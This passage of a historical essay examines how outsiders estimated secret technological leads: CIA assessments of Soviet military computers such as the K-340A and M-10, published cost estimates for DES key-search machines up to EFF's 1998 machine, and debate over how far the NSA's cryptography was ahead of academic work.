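| Microprocessors | 4 to 6 years |
| 16-bit minicomputers | 4 to 6 years |
| Mainframes | 7 to 8 years |
| Software for large systems | 5 to 10 years |
| High-performance magnetic disks | about 10 years |
| Magnetic tape drives | 18 years |

These figures compare the first machine on each side. The analysts thought the lead would be several years longer if they also accounted for quality and the number of machines built, and about four years longer for mainframes.

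Other estimates were similar. A 1983 US intelligence estimate, partly reproduced in the CIA's *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II*, put the technology available for future Soviet military systems about five years behind the West in general, but up to 15 years behind in some areas of computing. Time magazine reported that Western experts saw a lag of three to ten years. Its readers were therefore about as well informed about the general size of the lag as people who read the secret reports.

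In May 1986, the CIA estimated that Soviet supercomputing was about ten years behind the West and that the best Soviet scientific computers were at least 20 times slower than Western ones. The agency later released this assessment in a collection with comments by Smith, *CIA's Analysis of Soviet Science and Technology*. The lag and the speed ratio roughly agree, since a 20-fold increase takes 8.6 years if speeds double every two years.

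Academics working from published sources listed individual machines. Wolcott and Goodman's *High-speed computers of the Soviet Union* (1988) surveyed projects from the mid-1960s onward. In *Scientific Computing in the Soviet Union* (1989), Goodman, McHenry and Wolcott put the speed of the BESM-6 at one million instructions per second and that of the newer M-10 at five million. They dated the M-10 to 1979 but warned that their dates were estimates. They noted that little had been heard of the machine since its chief designer, Mikhail Kartsev, died in 1983.

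### What the secret machines were

Some of the military machines were quite slow. The M-40 used vacuum tubes and transistors and did up to 40,000 operations per second. It still took part in a March 1961 test in which, according to the Russian online computing museum computer-museum.ru, a missile destroyed the warhead of a ballistic missile for the first time anywhere.

Meanwhile, Kartsev had been working on the M-4, a transistor computer for an experimental radar. The first two were ready in 1959. According to the museum's *Mikhail Alexanderovich Kartsev*, he insisted on redesigning it after the government had ordered production. The new version, the M-4M, was ready in 1964 and did 220,000 operations per second. Production lasted until 1985, and the military installed more than 100.

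The K-340A was much faster, though its designers also had to use separate transistors. It came from an institute that worked on military radar, and two factories built more than fifty between 1966 and 1973. In *Modular*, Malashevich and Malashevich (2011) explain that much of its speed came from residue arithmetic, an unusual way of representing numbers.

When an ordinary binary computer adds two long numbers, a carry may have to travel through every digit before the answer is ready. The K-340A stored each number as a set of remainders after division by 2, 5, 13, 17, 19, 23, 29, 31, 61 and 63. No two of these divisors share a factor, so every whole number below their product, about 3.3 trillion, has its own set of remainders.

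A smaller system with the divisors 3, 5 and 7 shows how the arithmetic works. The number 17 leaves the remainders 2, 2 and 3, and the number 6 leaves 0, 1 and 6. Multiplying these in pairs gives 0, 2 and 18, and 18 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 7. The only number below 105 with the remainders 0, 2 and 4 is 102, which is 17 × 6. Each remainder of the answer depends only on the two remainders for the same divisor, so nothing is carried between them. The K-340A could therefore use ten small circuits at the same time, each handling at most six of the number's 45 bits.

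Residue arithmetic makes comparison and division harder, because the remainders don't show at a glance that, for example, 102 is larger than 17. But radar signal processing consists largely of additions and multiplications. The designers also split the memory into 16 blocks and had the processor alternate between them, which nearly eliminated waiting, and they put two operations into each instruction.

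Malashevich and Malashevich put the K-340A's speed at 1.2 million instructions per second, or up to 2.4 million single operations. In their list of computers known by the end of 1966, the fastest American machine, the CDC 6600, does 2.5 million additions per second and IBM's 360/75 does one million. The K-340A was therefore close to the best American machine in the one kind of work that suited it, but it would have compared less well on general scientific problems. Malashevich and Malashevich both belong to the Moscow electronics industry that took over the K-340A's design team, and they admire the machines.

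Goodman and colleagues list Kartsev's M-10 as having eight processors and a cycle time of 1.8 microseconds. At one operation per cycle, each processor would do only about 560,000 operations per second, slower than the BESM-6, but all eight together would do 4.4 million. Kartsev made the processors work in lockstep, all starting their next operation at the same moment. This wastes time whenever one operation takes longer than the others, but the machine needs little software to coordinate its processors. The Elbrus instead assigned separate tasks to whichever processors were free. The CIA suspected that its designers lacked a working operating system for more than two processors, since nearly all the Elbrus machines that one informant knew of had only one.

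The first factory-built M-10 was working in 1973. Soviet industry built several dozen over about 15 years, and the military used them mainly for early warning of missile attacks. According to the museum, the M-10 simulated plasma 20 times faster than the BESM-6, even when the problem fitted into the BESM-6's memory. The published speeds would suggest a factor of five. The museum gives no measurements to support its figure, but operations per second could plausibly have understated the M-10's performance on problems that kept all its processors busy.

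### How well the estimates did

Later accounts support the CIA's view that Soviet chips and manufacturing were far behind. In 1967 Kartsev proposed the M-9, a computer that would have performed about a billion operations per second, but he could not build it because the necessary components did not exist. The K-340A's designers turned to residue arithmetic while their transistors were slow. The Soviet Union put three computers on board its long-range missiles, where the United States used one, so that a failure would not ruin the flight. No one seems to have recalculated the lags from Soviet factory records, so it is hard to say whether the CIA's estimate of five years should have been four or seven.

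The agency did worse on individual military machines. By the end of 1970, the two factories making the K-340A had probably built about thirty, if they worked at a steady pace. The Soviet Union would then have had roughly twice as many computers in the BESM-6's speed class as the CIA counted. The analysts' list of eight significant computer plants omitted the Sverdlovsk factory that made the K-340A and the Zagorsk factory that the government had chosen for the M-4. Only 22 of the about 1,220 installed computers in their sample belonged to military organisations, and the analysts warned that Soviet secrecy made this share too low. The memorandum came from the CIA's economic research office, so analysts elsewhere in the agency may have known more.

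Thirty extra computers hardly affect an estimate of 5,200 built between 1955 and 1969, but they matter much more in a count of the Soviet military's fast computers.

The agency's method of pairing Soviet products with American ones helps explain the error. It worked for copies, because each had an American original with a known delivery date, but the K-340A had no original and so no date to subtract. In 1985 the analysts still relied on civilian machines, assuming that these showed what the military could do with general-purpose computers. That was reasonable for chips, because civilian and military chips came from the same industry, but civilian machines could not reveal a special-purpose design that no civilian customer wanted.

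A foreign specialist could nonetheless have read about residue arithmetic. The Czech researchers Miroslav Valach and Antonín Svoboda had proposed it in Prague in 1955, and Soviet mathematicians published articles and books on it in the 1960s and 1970s. As with Harvest, the idea was public long before outsiders learned how an agency was using it.

Western analysts knew about the M-10 mainly because Kartsev wanted civilian scientists to use it. He fought for permission to publish, and his article on the machine appeared in May 1979, about six years after the first one was working. The CIA made good use of the article in a 1985 report, accepting his average speed of more than five million operations per second and suggesting that the M-10 may have been the most powerful computer in the Soviet Union until a new mainframe appeared. But Goodman and colleagues dated the M-10 to the year of the article,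 so Soviet engineers seemed to have built it about six years later than they did.

After Kartsev's death, the lack of news about the M-10 could have meant that the project was over, or only that nobody was left to argue for publication. The CIA correctly expected his institute to keep improving the design through the 1980s. His next machine, the M-13, went into production in 1984. It doesn't appear in the tables by Goodman and colleagues or in the list of machines examined in *Soviet high-speed computers* (Wolcott and Goodman, 1990). The museum's biography of Kartsev doesn't give the M-13's speed, so the machine can't be used to test the CIA's claim that the best Soviet machines were at least 20 times slower than Western ones.

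The M-10 was consistent with that claim, since 20 times five million is 100 million operations per second, which CIA analysts would have expected of a supercomputer. The errors were therefore mostly underestimates of how far a few military machines had moved ahead of other Soviet computers. Nothing disclosed since 1991 suggests that the Soviet Union was secretly ahead of the United States in computing as a whole.

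Analysts may also have been too sceptical about one publicly known machine, the PS-2000, which had up to 64 small processors that all carried out the same instruction on different data. The CIA dismissed the "extraordinarily high speeds" reported in the Soviet press and thought it more realistic that the machine had halved the time for one modelling problem. Four years later, Goodman and colleagues listed a peak of 200 million instructions per second and called it the fastest Soviet system in series production. Both assessments could be right, because few problems keep 64 processors busy. Peak speeds are hard to interpret for the same reason when judging China's unlisted machines today.

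The CIA's inferences from Soviet computers to Soviet weapons were weaker. In 1985 it thought, with "reasonable confidence", that a lack of fast computers had stopped, delayed or weakened some Soviet military systems, and it gave missile defence as an example. A later residue machine, the 5E53, is a counterexample. Its designers had tested a pilot model by early 1971, and factory production was already beginning in 1972 when the government stopped work on the system that was to use it. The designers claimed 40 million operations per second for the whole computer, but that total is doubtful, since its four main processors did 6.6 million each, or about 26 million together.

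Missing information could also make the CIA overestimate a weapon. The agency had estimated that the Flat Twin, a Soviet missile-defence radar, could search 45 degrees to either side. In October 1991, after a new analysis of the radar's antenna, it cut the estimate to less than 10 degrees and concluded that a nationwide defence would need about 30 percent more of the radars than it had thought.

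## Pricing an unseen DES-breaking machine, 1977–1998

CIA analysts could learn about Soviet computers from articles, trade fairs and emigrants, but American cryptographers had no comparable sources on the NSA's machines. When some cryptographers began to suspect in 1975 that the NSA would be able to break a new national cipher, they designed their own machine to break it and estimated its cost.

The Data Encryption Standard (DES) is a cipher that IBM designed and the US government adopted in 1977 to protect its unclassified data. Banks came to rely on it for transferring money. DES scrambles a message in 64-bit blocks, in 16 rounds controlled by a 56-bit key. The procedure is public, so only the key is secret. Someone who has one block of the original text and its encrypted version can encrypt the original under one key after another until the result matches. Cryptographers call this *key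 search*.

Whitfield Diffie, who later helped to invent public-key cryptography, heard in the fall of 1974 that an IBM cipher was about to become a national standard. Diffie (1998), in *Foreword to Cracking DES*, recalls thinking that the NSA would not want a standard it could not read, but that endorsing a weak cipher would badly embarrass the agency if anyone found out. When the government published the proposed design in March 1975, he suspected that the NSA had kept the number of keys small enough for a very expensive machine to search, even if the cipher itself was sound. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence later supported part of this suspicion, reporting in its *Unclassified Summary* (1978) that the NSA had convinced IBM that a shorter key was sufficient but had not tampered with the design.

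### A million chips

The average time to find a key is

T = 2^(k−1) / (n × r)

where k is the number of bits in the key, n is the number of search units working at once, and r is the number of keys that each unit tries per second. A key of k bits has 2^k possible values, and on average the right one turns up halfway through the search. For DES, 2^55 is about 36 million billion. Doubling the number of units halves the time, and adding one bit to the key doubles it. The units don't need to exchange results, so a builder can keep adding more for as long as the money lasts.

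Diffie and Hellman (1977), in *Exhaustive Cryptanalysis of the NBS Data Encryption Standard*, proposed a machine with a million chips, each trying a million keys per second. It would try 10^12 keys per second and find the right one in about ten hours. At $10 each, the chips would cost $10 million, and they doubled this to pay for power supplies and control circuits. If the owner wrote off the $20 million over five years of constant use, each key found would cost about $5,000.

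Diffie first estimated $650 million for a machine that would take a week. His final estimate with Hellman was $20 million for a machine that would take about a day, which reduced the product of cost and time by a factor of more than 200. Chips improved far less than that in two years, so most of the reduction probably came from thinking harder about the design.

The National Bureau of Standards, responsible for DES, had held a workshop on the question in August 1976, with 20 participants from industry, universities and government. Meissner (1976), in *Report of the Workshop on Estimation of Significant Advances in Computer Technology*, summarised their estimate that a machine able to try every key in about a day would cost several tens of millions of dollars and could not be in operation before 1990. Manufacturers could already make chips that were dense, fast, cheap or low-power, but could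 not yet combine all four qualities in one chip. The participants also heard that a single order for a million chips would not be considered large, which suggests that the purchase alone might not have attracted attention.

The Senate committee's account of the same workshop was more reassuring. The committee reported that most participants expected a $10 million to $12 million machine would take between six months and ten years to try every key. It said only one scientist argued that a $72 million machine could do it in a day by 1990. The committee also repeated the Bureau's statement that its existing equipment would need 17,000 years, a figure for a single unit that the Bureau had built for testing rather than speed. A million such units would have tried every key in about six days.

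The workshop was probably right that the chip Diffie and Hellman wanted did not exist yet. Ten years after their paper, engineers were developing DES chips that did 512,000 encryptions per second, about half the speed Diffie and Hellman had assumed. A million of those chips would still have found a key in about 20 hours on average.

### Wiener's design

By the early 1990s, people had made many claims about how fast a machine could search for DES keys, and nobody could verify them. Michael Wiener, of Bell-Northern Research in Ottawa, wanted to avoid adding another unverifiable claim, so his paper *Efficient DES Key Search* (1993) included a chip design complete down to the individual logic gates, along with designs for the boards and cabinets.

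The chip worked like an assembly line, with a separate circuit for each of the 16 rounds of DES. At every clock tick, a new key entered the first circuit and each earlier trial moved on by one round. A trial took 16 ticks, but the chip completed one every tick, so at 50 million ticks per second it tried 50 million keys per second. It had almost nothing to communicate until it found a match, so it did not need fast, expensive connections.

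Wiener put the cost of making each chip at $10.50. A cabinet with 5,760 chips would cost $100,000, so a million dollars would buy ten cabinets with 57,600 chips. The formula then gives an average search time of 2^55 / (57,600 × 50 million) seconds, or about 3.5 hours. Three people could develop the machine in ten months for another $500,000. Reliability had been a serious objection to the machines of the 1970s, but Wiener calculated that his would find about 270 keys between failures.

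Wiener chose a mature manufacturing process so that none of his figures would depend on predictions about future chips. *Efficient DES Key Search An Update* (Wiener, 1997) revised the design. Four copies of the circuit now fitted into the same area, and Wiener assumed that the clock would run only 1.5 times as fast, which made each chip six times as fast for the same money. This cut the million-dollar machine's average search time to 35 minutes.

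Gilmore (1993), in *Crack DES in 3.5 hours for only $1,500,000!*, spread news of the design by email within weeks, quoting a price that included the development cost. Diffie later recalled Wiener also observing that a director at Bell-Northern Research could have hidden the whole expense in a department's budget, which would have been easier still for a government agency.

### From budgets to attack times

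In late 1995 seven specialists, including Diffie and Wiener, met in Chicago to work out how long keys should be. In *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security*, Blaze, Diffie and colleagues (1996) calculated what attackers with different budgets could do to a 56-bit key. They considered FPGAs, which anyone could buy and reprogram, and custom chips, which only a well-funded attacker could commission.

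| Attacker | Budget | Time with FPGAs | Time with custom chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker | $400 | 38 years | – |
| Small business | $10,000 | 556 days | – |
| Corporate department | $300,000 | 19 days | 3 hours |
| Big company | $10 million | 13 hours | 6 minutes |
| Intelligence agency | $300 million | – | 12 seconds |

Readers could check these figures against the component prices. An FPGA that tried 30 million keys per second cost $200, or about $400 mounted on a card, so $10,000 bought 25 of them. The formula gives 2^55 / (25 × 30 million) seconds, which is 556 days. A custom chip cost $10 and tried 200 million keys per second. If the attacker spends everything on chips, the formula gives about half the time listed for custom chips. The formula matches the listed times if each chip needs another $10 for its board and power supply, the same allowance that Diffie and Hellman had made.

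Blaze and colleagues guessed at a $300 million budget for an intelligence agency. They defended the figure by pointing out that the United States had spent more on the Glomar Explorer, a ship built to salvage one Russian submarine. They thought a machine for breaking the world's most popular cipher would be easier to justify.

"Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security" recommended keys of at least 75 bits. The $300 million machine would take about 70 days to find a 75-bit key. For data that had to remain secret for 20 years, the paper assumed that computing power per dollar would double every 18 months, or a little over 13 times in total. Each doubling cancels one bit of the key, so the paper added 14 bits and rounded the total up to 90.

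### What officials said

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American civil liberties group, noticed that government officials were giving Congress very different figures. It quotes several in *Overview*, the first chapter of its 1998 book *Cracking DES*. In June 1997 FBI director Louis Freeh told a House committee that thousands of computers working together for four months might decrypt one message. In March 1998 Robert Litt of the Justice Department told a Senate subcommittee that the job had taken 14,000 Pentium-class computers more than four months.

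In a public contest in 1997, volunteers on the internet found a DES key with ordinary computers. William Crowell, the NSA's deputy director, told a House committee that this had taken 78,000 computers 96 days, and that the same effort would have taken 7,000 years with a 64-bit key. But a 64-bit key has only 256 times as many possible values as a DES key, and 256 times 96 days is 67 years. The volunteers had been lucky to find the key after a quarter of the search, but at their average speed they could still have tried every 64-bit key in about 270 years. Wiener had estimated in 1993 that a $10 million machine would find a 64-bit key in 3.7 days.

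The larger problem with the testimony was its choice of hardware. DES runs slowly in software because an ordinary processor has to imitate operations that a custom chip can do directly. Wiener calculated that 21 of his updated chips would match the combined speed of all the computers in the 1997 contest. At $10.50 each, they would have cost about $220.

EFF concluded that the officials were either lying or incompetent, but conceded that some of the testimony could have been literally true. The FBI may well have had no machine for breaking DES, and the government removed passages from the transcript before releasing it, so the committee heard more than the public did. The testimony was nearly worthless as evidence of what the NSA had, because an official who knew whether a secret DES machine existed would have had good reason to talk about Pentiums either way.

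### The machine EFF built

EFF decided it had to build the machine because another paper would not change anyone's mind. It worked with Paul Kocher's company Cryptography Research and the chip design firm Advanced Wireless Technologies. The team had fewer than ten people, none of them full-time. They budgeted $210,000, with $80,000 for labour and $130,000 for materials. They mounted the boards in cabinets from old Sun workstations.

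Their chip was less elegant than Wiener's. It contained 24 small search units, each of which took 16 clock ticks to try a key. At 40 million ticks per second, a unit tried 2.5 million keys per second. They planned 24 boards with 64 chips each, or 36,864 units in all. The formula gives 2^55 / (36,864 × 2.5 million), or about 391,000 seconds (4.5 days).

The machine could also search when nobody knew any of the original text exactly, as is common in real codebreaking. Each unit decrypted a block of eight characters and checked whether all of them were plausible. For ordinary writing, that meant letters, digits, spaces and common punctuation, which made up about 69 of the 256 possible values for a character. A wrong key would produce one of these about a quarter of the time, and eight in a row about once in 65,536 tries. Keys that passed were given the same test on a second block, which left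 about 17 million of the 72 million billion possible keys, few enough for an ordinary PC to check.

In July 1998 the machine won a contest run by the security company RSA. EFF reported that it had searched 88 billion keys per second for 56 hours. It had therefore tried about a quarter of all the keys, so this search was lucky too, and an average search would have taken nearly five days. According to Cryptography Research's *DES Key Search Project*, the finished machine had 27 boards and just over 37,000 working search units, and the whole project cost less than $250,000, so the plan had been accurate.

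EFF called its 1998 machine the first unclassified hardware for breaking DES. Its builders wrote that nothing in it was revolutionary, and that similar machines, slower or more expensive, could have been built five or ten years earlier. If the NSA had built one in 1988, it would have been ten years ahead, mainly because few outsiders had a reason to build such a machine, as was the case with Harvest.

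### How accurate the prices were

Schneier was too generous when he wrote, after EFF's success, that predictions from the late 1970s, the 1980s and the early 1990s about the cost of a DES-breaking machine had been "dead-on" (*The Current State of DES*, Dr. Dobb's Journal, 1998). In 1981 Robert Jueneman, who worked for a satellite company, predicted that $500,000 would buy a machine that could find a key every hour by 1985, and that $10 million would buy one that could find a key every two seconds by 1995. Diffie calls the second prediction remarkably close to an estimate made fifteen years later. If he means the 1996 report by Blaze and colleagues, the two are not close, because that report estimated six minutes per key for the same budget. Garon and Outerbridge instead underestimated the speed, predicting that a million-dollar machine would need nine days per key in 1995.

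The estimates are easier to compare if each budget is scaled to a million dollars of hardware, without design costs.

| Estimate | Average time for $1 million |
|---|---|
| Diffie and Hellman, 1977 | 8 days |
| Jueneman, for 1985 | 30 minutes |
| Wiener, 1993 | 3.5 hours |
| Jueneman, for 1995 | 20 seconds |
| Garon and Outerbridge, for 1995 | 9 days |
| Blaze and colleagues, late 1995 | 1 hour |
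| Wiener, 1997 | 35 minutes |
| EFF's machine, 1998 | 14 hours |

The two forecasts for 1995 differ by a factor of nearly 40,000. Estimates that used chips available at the time agree much more closely. Wiener's two designs and the 1996 report form a plausible sequence, in which the time to find a key falls by a factor of six in about four years.

Measured by the cost of its materials, EFF's machine was 24 times as expensive for its speed as the machine Wiener had described a year earlier, and four times as expensive as his 1993 design. It therefore does not confirm his prices, although people often cite it as if it did. It was probably more expensive because EFF bought fewer than two thousand chips, where Wiener had assumed tens of thousands, and spent little on design. Its builders said that more design work would have made the chips cheaper or faster. The machine did prove that a DES key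 search machine could work and that a small group could afford one. A large agency could presumably have come closer to Wiener's price, but nobody had tested that in public.

### What a price can establish

These calculations show what a hidden builder could have had. If anyone can buy a machine that finds a DES key in 3.5 hours for a million dollars, an agency willing to spend that much can have one at least as good. Stewart (1997) used this argument in *Who's ahead*, a message to a mailing list, to conclude that the public had to presume the NSA could do at least as well as a Wiener machine. That presumption is enough for someone choosing a cipher, because a sensible user avoids any cipher that an opponent could break cheaply, even without evidence that the opponent has broken it.

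A price estimate alone can't establish what the NSA actually had. EFF guessed that the agency was on its fourth or fifth generation of DES machines, with suitcase-sized units for use in the field and larger ones that found a key in seconds. It offered no evidence except the NSA's budget and mission. The guess is plausible for the 1990s, when a machine cost very little compared with the value of reading messages in the world's most popular cipher. It is much weaker for 1977, when the machine would have cost at least $20 million and depended on chips that manufacturers might not have been able to make. An agency may also have had cheaper ways to read the same messages, such as stealing the keys.

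Because an attacker's power is so hard to gauge, *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes* instead assumes that DES was secure enough for commercial use until 1982 and extrapolates the required effort from there. This avoids guessing an agency's budget but requires a judgement about how safe DES was in 1982, which is also uncertain if the worry is that the NSA could already break it.

Errors in guessing the budget matter less than they might seem to. An agency that spends ten times as much as expected finds keys ten times faster, which is equivalent to shortening the key by 3.3 bits. Chip quality matters in the same way. *DES is Not Secure*, from FreeS/WAN, a project that wrote free encryption software, calculated that $200 million worth of EFF's technology would find a key in six and a half minutes. With the chips that Blaze and colleagues assumed, the same budget would reduce that to 18 seconds.

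FreeS/WAN warned that a secret agency might have better chips than the public, or a better method of attack than key search. Estimators can allow for better chips by increasing r, the speed of each unit, or n, the number of units a budget buys. Chips a hundred times as good would offset 6.6 bits of key length. With them, the $300 million machine would find a 75-bit key in about 17 hours rather than 70 days, but it would still need more than 60 years for a 90-bit key. Stewart recommended allowing the NSA "a few bits of keyspace just in case", and by the formula each added bit doubles the search time.

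A much larger advantage in chips is unlikely, because the NSA had bought its earlier machines from the same industry as everyone else. If chips became twice as good every two years, chips a thousand times as good would have put the NSA about 20 years ahead.

The formula cannot account for a secret mathematical shortcut, because it assumes that the attacker has to try the keys one by one. Blaze and colleagues stated this assumption and added that cryptographers would regard it as rash. A shortcut that saved 20 of the 56 bits would have let EFF's machine find a key in less than half a second with no extra chips. By 1993 researchers had published two shortcuts, differential and linear cryptanalysis, but each needed about 2^47 blocks of known or chosen text, roughly a million gigabytes. Wiener therefore still considered key search the practical attack, though he could not tell from component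 prices whether the NSA had found a better shortcut.

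## How far ahead the NSA was, since 1990

Most arguments about the NSA's lead since 1990 concern secret mathematical shortcuts. Estimates of its length range from about three years to thirty. Few people who give one say whether they mean a lead in attacks, ciphers or machines, although the evidence differs for each.

### What people have claimed

In one online exchange, a participant wrote that most people believed the NSA to be "roughly 30 years" ahead of published cryptography. The evidence was three cases in which academics had later caught up, involving DES, public-key cryptography and elliptic curves. An opponent called thirty years impossible and offered a bet at 15 to 1. The opponent thought a general lead of three years was plausible, perhaps with ten years in some narrow field that few outsiders study, and argued that the three cases would imply about five years at most, even if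 they all held up. Another participant thought thirty years was an overstatement but still expected a significant lead in codebreaking and perhaps a two-year lead in hacking.

In 2008 Blaze asked whether the NSA was a strong centre of expertise, slightly ahead because of its focus, or a mathematical superpower that could break every public cipher. He found hints of both. The cipher DES had resisted an attack that academics discovered only much later, and Skipjack, a cipher the NSA designed in secret, had withstood newer attacks, though narrowly. But SHA, the agency's function for computing digital fingerprints of files, had to be corrected early on, and the protocol of the agency's Clipper encryption chip had weaknesses.

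In March 2010, Brian Snow, a former technical director at the NSA, told the RSA Conference, a computer security event, that the agency was still ahead by "a handful of years", according to IT World Canada's *Former NSA tech chief*. He said the gap had been huge in the 1980s, but the agency had been losing ground for twenty years, and both sides were now moving slowly in a mature field. Waters (2010), in *Cryptographers Warn About Security Dangers in the Cloud at RSA*, quotes him as saying "a small handful of years, on average". Snow attributed the remaining lead partly to the agency reading what academics publish while publishing nothing itself.

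Adi Shamir, one of the inventors of RSA encryption, objected on the same panel. He had looked through the titles of papers in the NSA's technical journals up to 1983, which the agency had declassified, and found none on public-key cryptography. He took this as a sign that the NSA had been behind. Snow replied that people who invent something in parallel may use different words for it. This is plausible because British government cryptographers had called their own version "non-secret encryption", which a search for the usual term would have missed. However, Snow did not name any paper that used a different term.

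Snow's estimate is probably the best that an insider has given in public. But he was speaking for himself, and he had been technical director of the part of the agency that protects American systems, so he may have known more about its ciphers than about its attacks. As a retired official, he also had some reason to defend the agency's reputation. However, he volunteered that its lead was shrinking, which he would hardly have done if he wanted to impress the audience.

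Whitfield Diffie suggested on the panel that much of the NSA's advantage came from problems that outsiders are not allowed to work on. Academics cannot legally intercept other people's communications, and the government would immediately classify private research on the control of nuclear weapons. Martin Hellman recalled that his colleagues in the 1970s had called cryptography a waste of time, because the NSA had a huge budget and a decades-long head start. They told him he would discover nothing new, and that the government would classify anything he did discover. Belief in a long lead can therefore help preserve it by discouraging outsiders from entering the field. Hellman's colleagues were wrong to discourage him, because he and Diffie went on to publish one of the most important ideas in the subject.

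### Discoveries with known dates

The longest lead that anyone can date is in differential cryptanalysis, an attack that compares the encryption of two messages. Suppose that two blocks of text, A and B, differ in a few chosen bits. When a cipher combines each of them with the same key K, the key cancels out of the difference:

(A ⊕ K) ⊕ (B ⊕ K) = A ⊕ B

The attacker therefore knows how the two blocks differ at this point without knowing the key. DES then uses fixed tables to replace groups of bits. The difference that comes out of a table depends on the actual values that went in, which depend on the key. If some differences come out much more often than others, an attacker with enough pairs of messages can work out which key bits fit the pattern best.

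IBM's designers knew about differential cryptanalysis by 1974 and chose the tables in DES to resist it. At the NSA's request, they kept it secret for two decades. Adi Shamir and Eli Biham rediscovered the attack and published it around 1990, about 16 years after IBM knew of it. Bruce Schneier recalls that it broke various academic and commercial ciphers that outsiders had thought secure. An agency that knew the attack could presumably have broken those ciphers from the day they appeared.

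However, the people known to have had the method in 1974 worked at IBM. If they found it without help, the NSA's lead over a good industrial laboratory was short or nonexistent, and the 16 years are how long the method stayed secret. The designers also don't seem to have chosen the tables to resist linear cryptanalysis, another attack on DES, which Mitsuru Matsui published in 1993. If the NSA had known that attack in the 1970s and wanted DES to be strong, it would probably have asked for different tables.

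Public-key cryptography lets two people who have never met agree on a secret over a line that others can hear. James Ellis of GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart, showed by 1970 that it was possible in principle, and his colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973. Diffie and Hellman published the general idea in 1976, and Shamir and two co-inventors independently found essentially the same method as Cocks in 1977. *Cryptography Is Dead?* (Lipton, 2013) puts the British lead at three years for many of the ideas in Diffie and Hellman's paper. GCHQ disclosed its work in December 1997.

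| Discovery | In secret | In the open | Lead | Disclosure lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idea of public-key cryptography | 1970 | 1976 | 6 years | 27 years |
| Method now called RSA | 1973 | 1977 | 4 years | 24 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 | about 1990 | about 16 years | about 20 years at IBM |

The thirty-year claim looks much like the last column, so it may be another case of taking the disclosure lag for the lead.

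All three discoveries also date from the early 1970s, when few academics worked on cryptography. The correction to SHA is a better guide to the 1990s. The US government published the function in 1993 and replaced it in 1995 because the NSA had found a flaw, which it did not describe. In 1998 two French researchers published an attack that worked much better on the original version than on the corrected one. The agency was about three or four years ahead of the open literature on this problem, but it had designed the function itself and missed the flaw at first. One case can't establish an average, but this one agrees well with Snow's figure.

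Hiring is weaker evidence. One of Blaze's correspondents remembered an algebraic geometer who left a university around 1975 to join the NSA. Algebraic geometry includes the study of elliptic curves, which nobody outside the agency proposed using for cryptography until 1985, so the hire could be a sign of a ten-year lead. But as Blaze replied, the agency also needed mathematicians for signal processing, databases and machine learning, so a new employee's old speciality reveals little about his job.

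### What the agency thought of outsiders

The NSA has declassified a few documents in which its staff discuss academic research. *What does the NSA think of academic cryptographers?* (Aaronson) quotes at length from one of them, a report by an unnamed employee who attended the cryptography conference Eurocrypt in 1992. The employee found almost nothing of interest to the agency and called this good news. He reported that academics had proposed no new cipher systems and no new attacks on old ones, and that their research was "remarkably far from our own lines of interest". He was especially rude about the theorists, whom he called philosophers. He read something he had brought with him during the talks on zero-knowledge proofs, which prove a statement without revealing why it is true.

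The trip report suggests that the two groups often had different goals, and a lead in years makes sense only when the goal is shared. In 1992 many academics were trying to find out what cryptography could be based on in theory. The employee was probably right that this work would not help him read anyone's messages that year, but Aaronson notes that in the 1980s the theorists had introduced concepts that later contributed to three Turing Awards, the highest prize in computer science.

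Aaronson also warns that the report is one opinionated person's complaint rather than agency policy. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, commented below the essay that the most interesting passage concerned MD5, a function with the same purpose as SHA. It gave him the impression that the NSA didn't know about attacks that academics would publish a few years later. He would have expected the agency to be far ahead in attacking such functions, since it probably had many more people working on them. The passage is modest evidence against a long lead, because the report's writer may not have been told what the agency knew, or may have kept quiet in a newsletter with many readers.

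A more sober NSA paper from the winter of 1989, which Blaze found among the declassified documents, presents an imaginary debate about whether to share cryptographic technology with other countries. Both sides accept that public expertise is growing fast. The side that opposes sharing relies on the gap between what cryptographers outside the agency know and what people actually install, not on better mathematics, where it seems to expect the agency's advantage to shrink.

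Later evidence suggests this was a good bet. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, gave journalists many of the agency's documents. The cryptographer Matthew Green, in *On NSA* (2013), listed ways to defeat encryption without solving the mathematics, such as exploiting bad software, persuading companies to insert back doors and getting someone to hand over the key. He was relieved that Schneier, who had seen the documents, thought the mathematics was sound. Lawson, in *Does anyone have video of this?* (2010), had similarly expected the NSA to be well ahead in bugging, covert software and back doors, but not to be breaking good ciphers with keys of 128 bits or more.

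In 2006 the US standards agency approved Dual_EC_DRBG, an elliptic-curve random number generator that the NSA had promoted. Two Microsoft researchers pointed out in 2007 that whoever chose its constants could have kept a secret that made the output predictable. The NSA had influence over the standard, but outsiders identified the possible flaw only about a year after its approval.

### A machine for one prime number

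The strongest published case that the NSA had a large codebreaking machine is *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (2015), by David Adrian, Karthikeyan Bhargavan and colleagues, usually called the Logjam paper. It describes how a known mathematical method and special hardware could be used against Diffie-Hellman key exchange, which computers use to agree on a secret key at the start of a connection.

The two computers share a large prime number p and a base g, both public. One picks a secret number a and sends the remainder when g^a is divided by p, and the other does the same with a secret number b. Each can then compute the remainder of g^(ab) and use it as the key. An eavesdropper has to recover a or b from the transmitted numbers, which means computing a discrete logarithm.

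With the best public method, nearly all the work of finding a discrete logarithm depends only on the prime p. An attacker can do this part once and then break each connection that uses the same prime with little extra computation. The Logjam team demonstrated this for a 512-bit prime that many servers still accepted. The preparation took a week, and breaking each connection then took about a minute.

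Most servers used stronger 1024-bit primes, but millions of them shared the same few. The team estimated that a machine built from special-purpose chips could complete the preparation for one such prime every year, and would cost a few hundred million dollars. Preparation for one prime would have let the machine's owner read connections to 18 percent of the million most popular secure websites. Preparation for another would have let the owner read connections to 66 percent of the servers for a common kind of virtual private network (VPN), which companies use to connect their offices and staff.

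This is the same kind of argument as the 1996 estimate for DES, but it uses a real budget from leaked documents instead of a guessed one. According to Snowden's documents, the NSA's budget was more than $10 billion in 2013, including over $1 billion for breaking into computer networks and several smaller programmes that each cost hundreds of millions a year. The machine would have fitted into that budget. It would also have met the main condition for a good investment in fixed-function hardware, because millions of servers had used the same primes for years.

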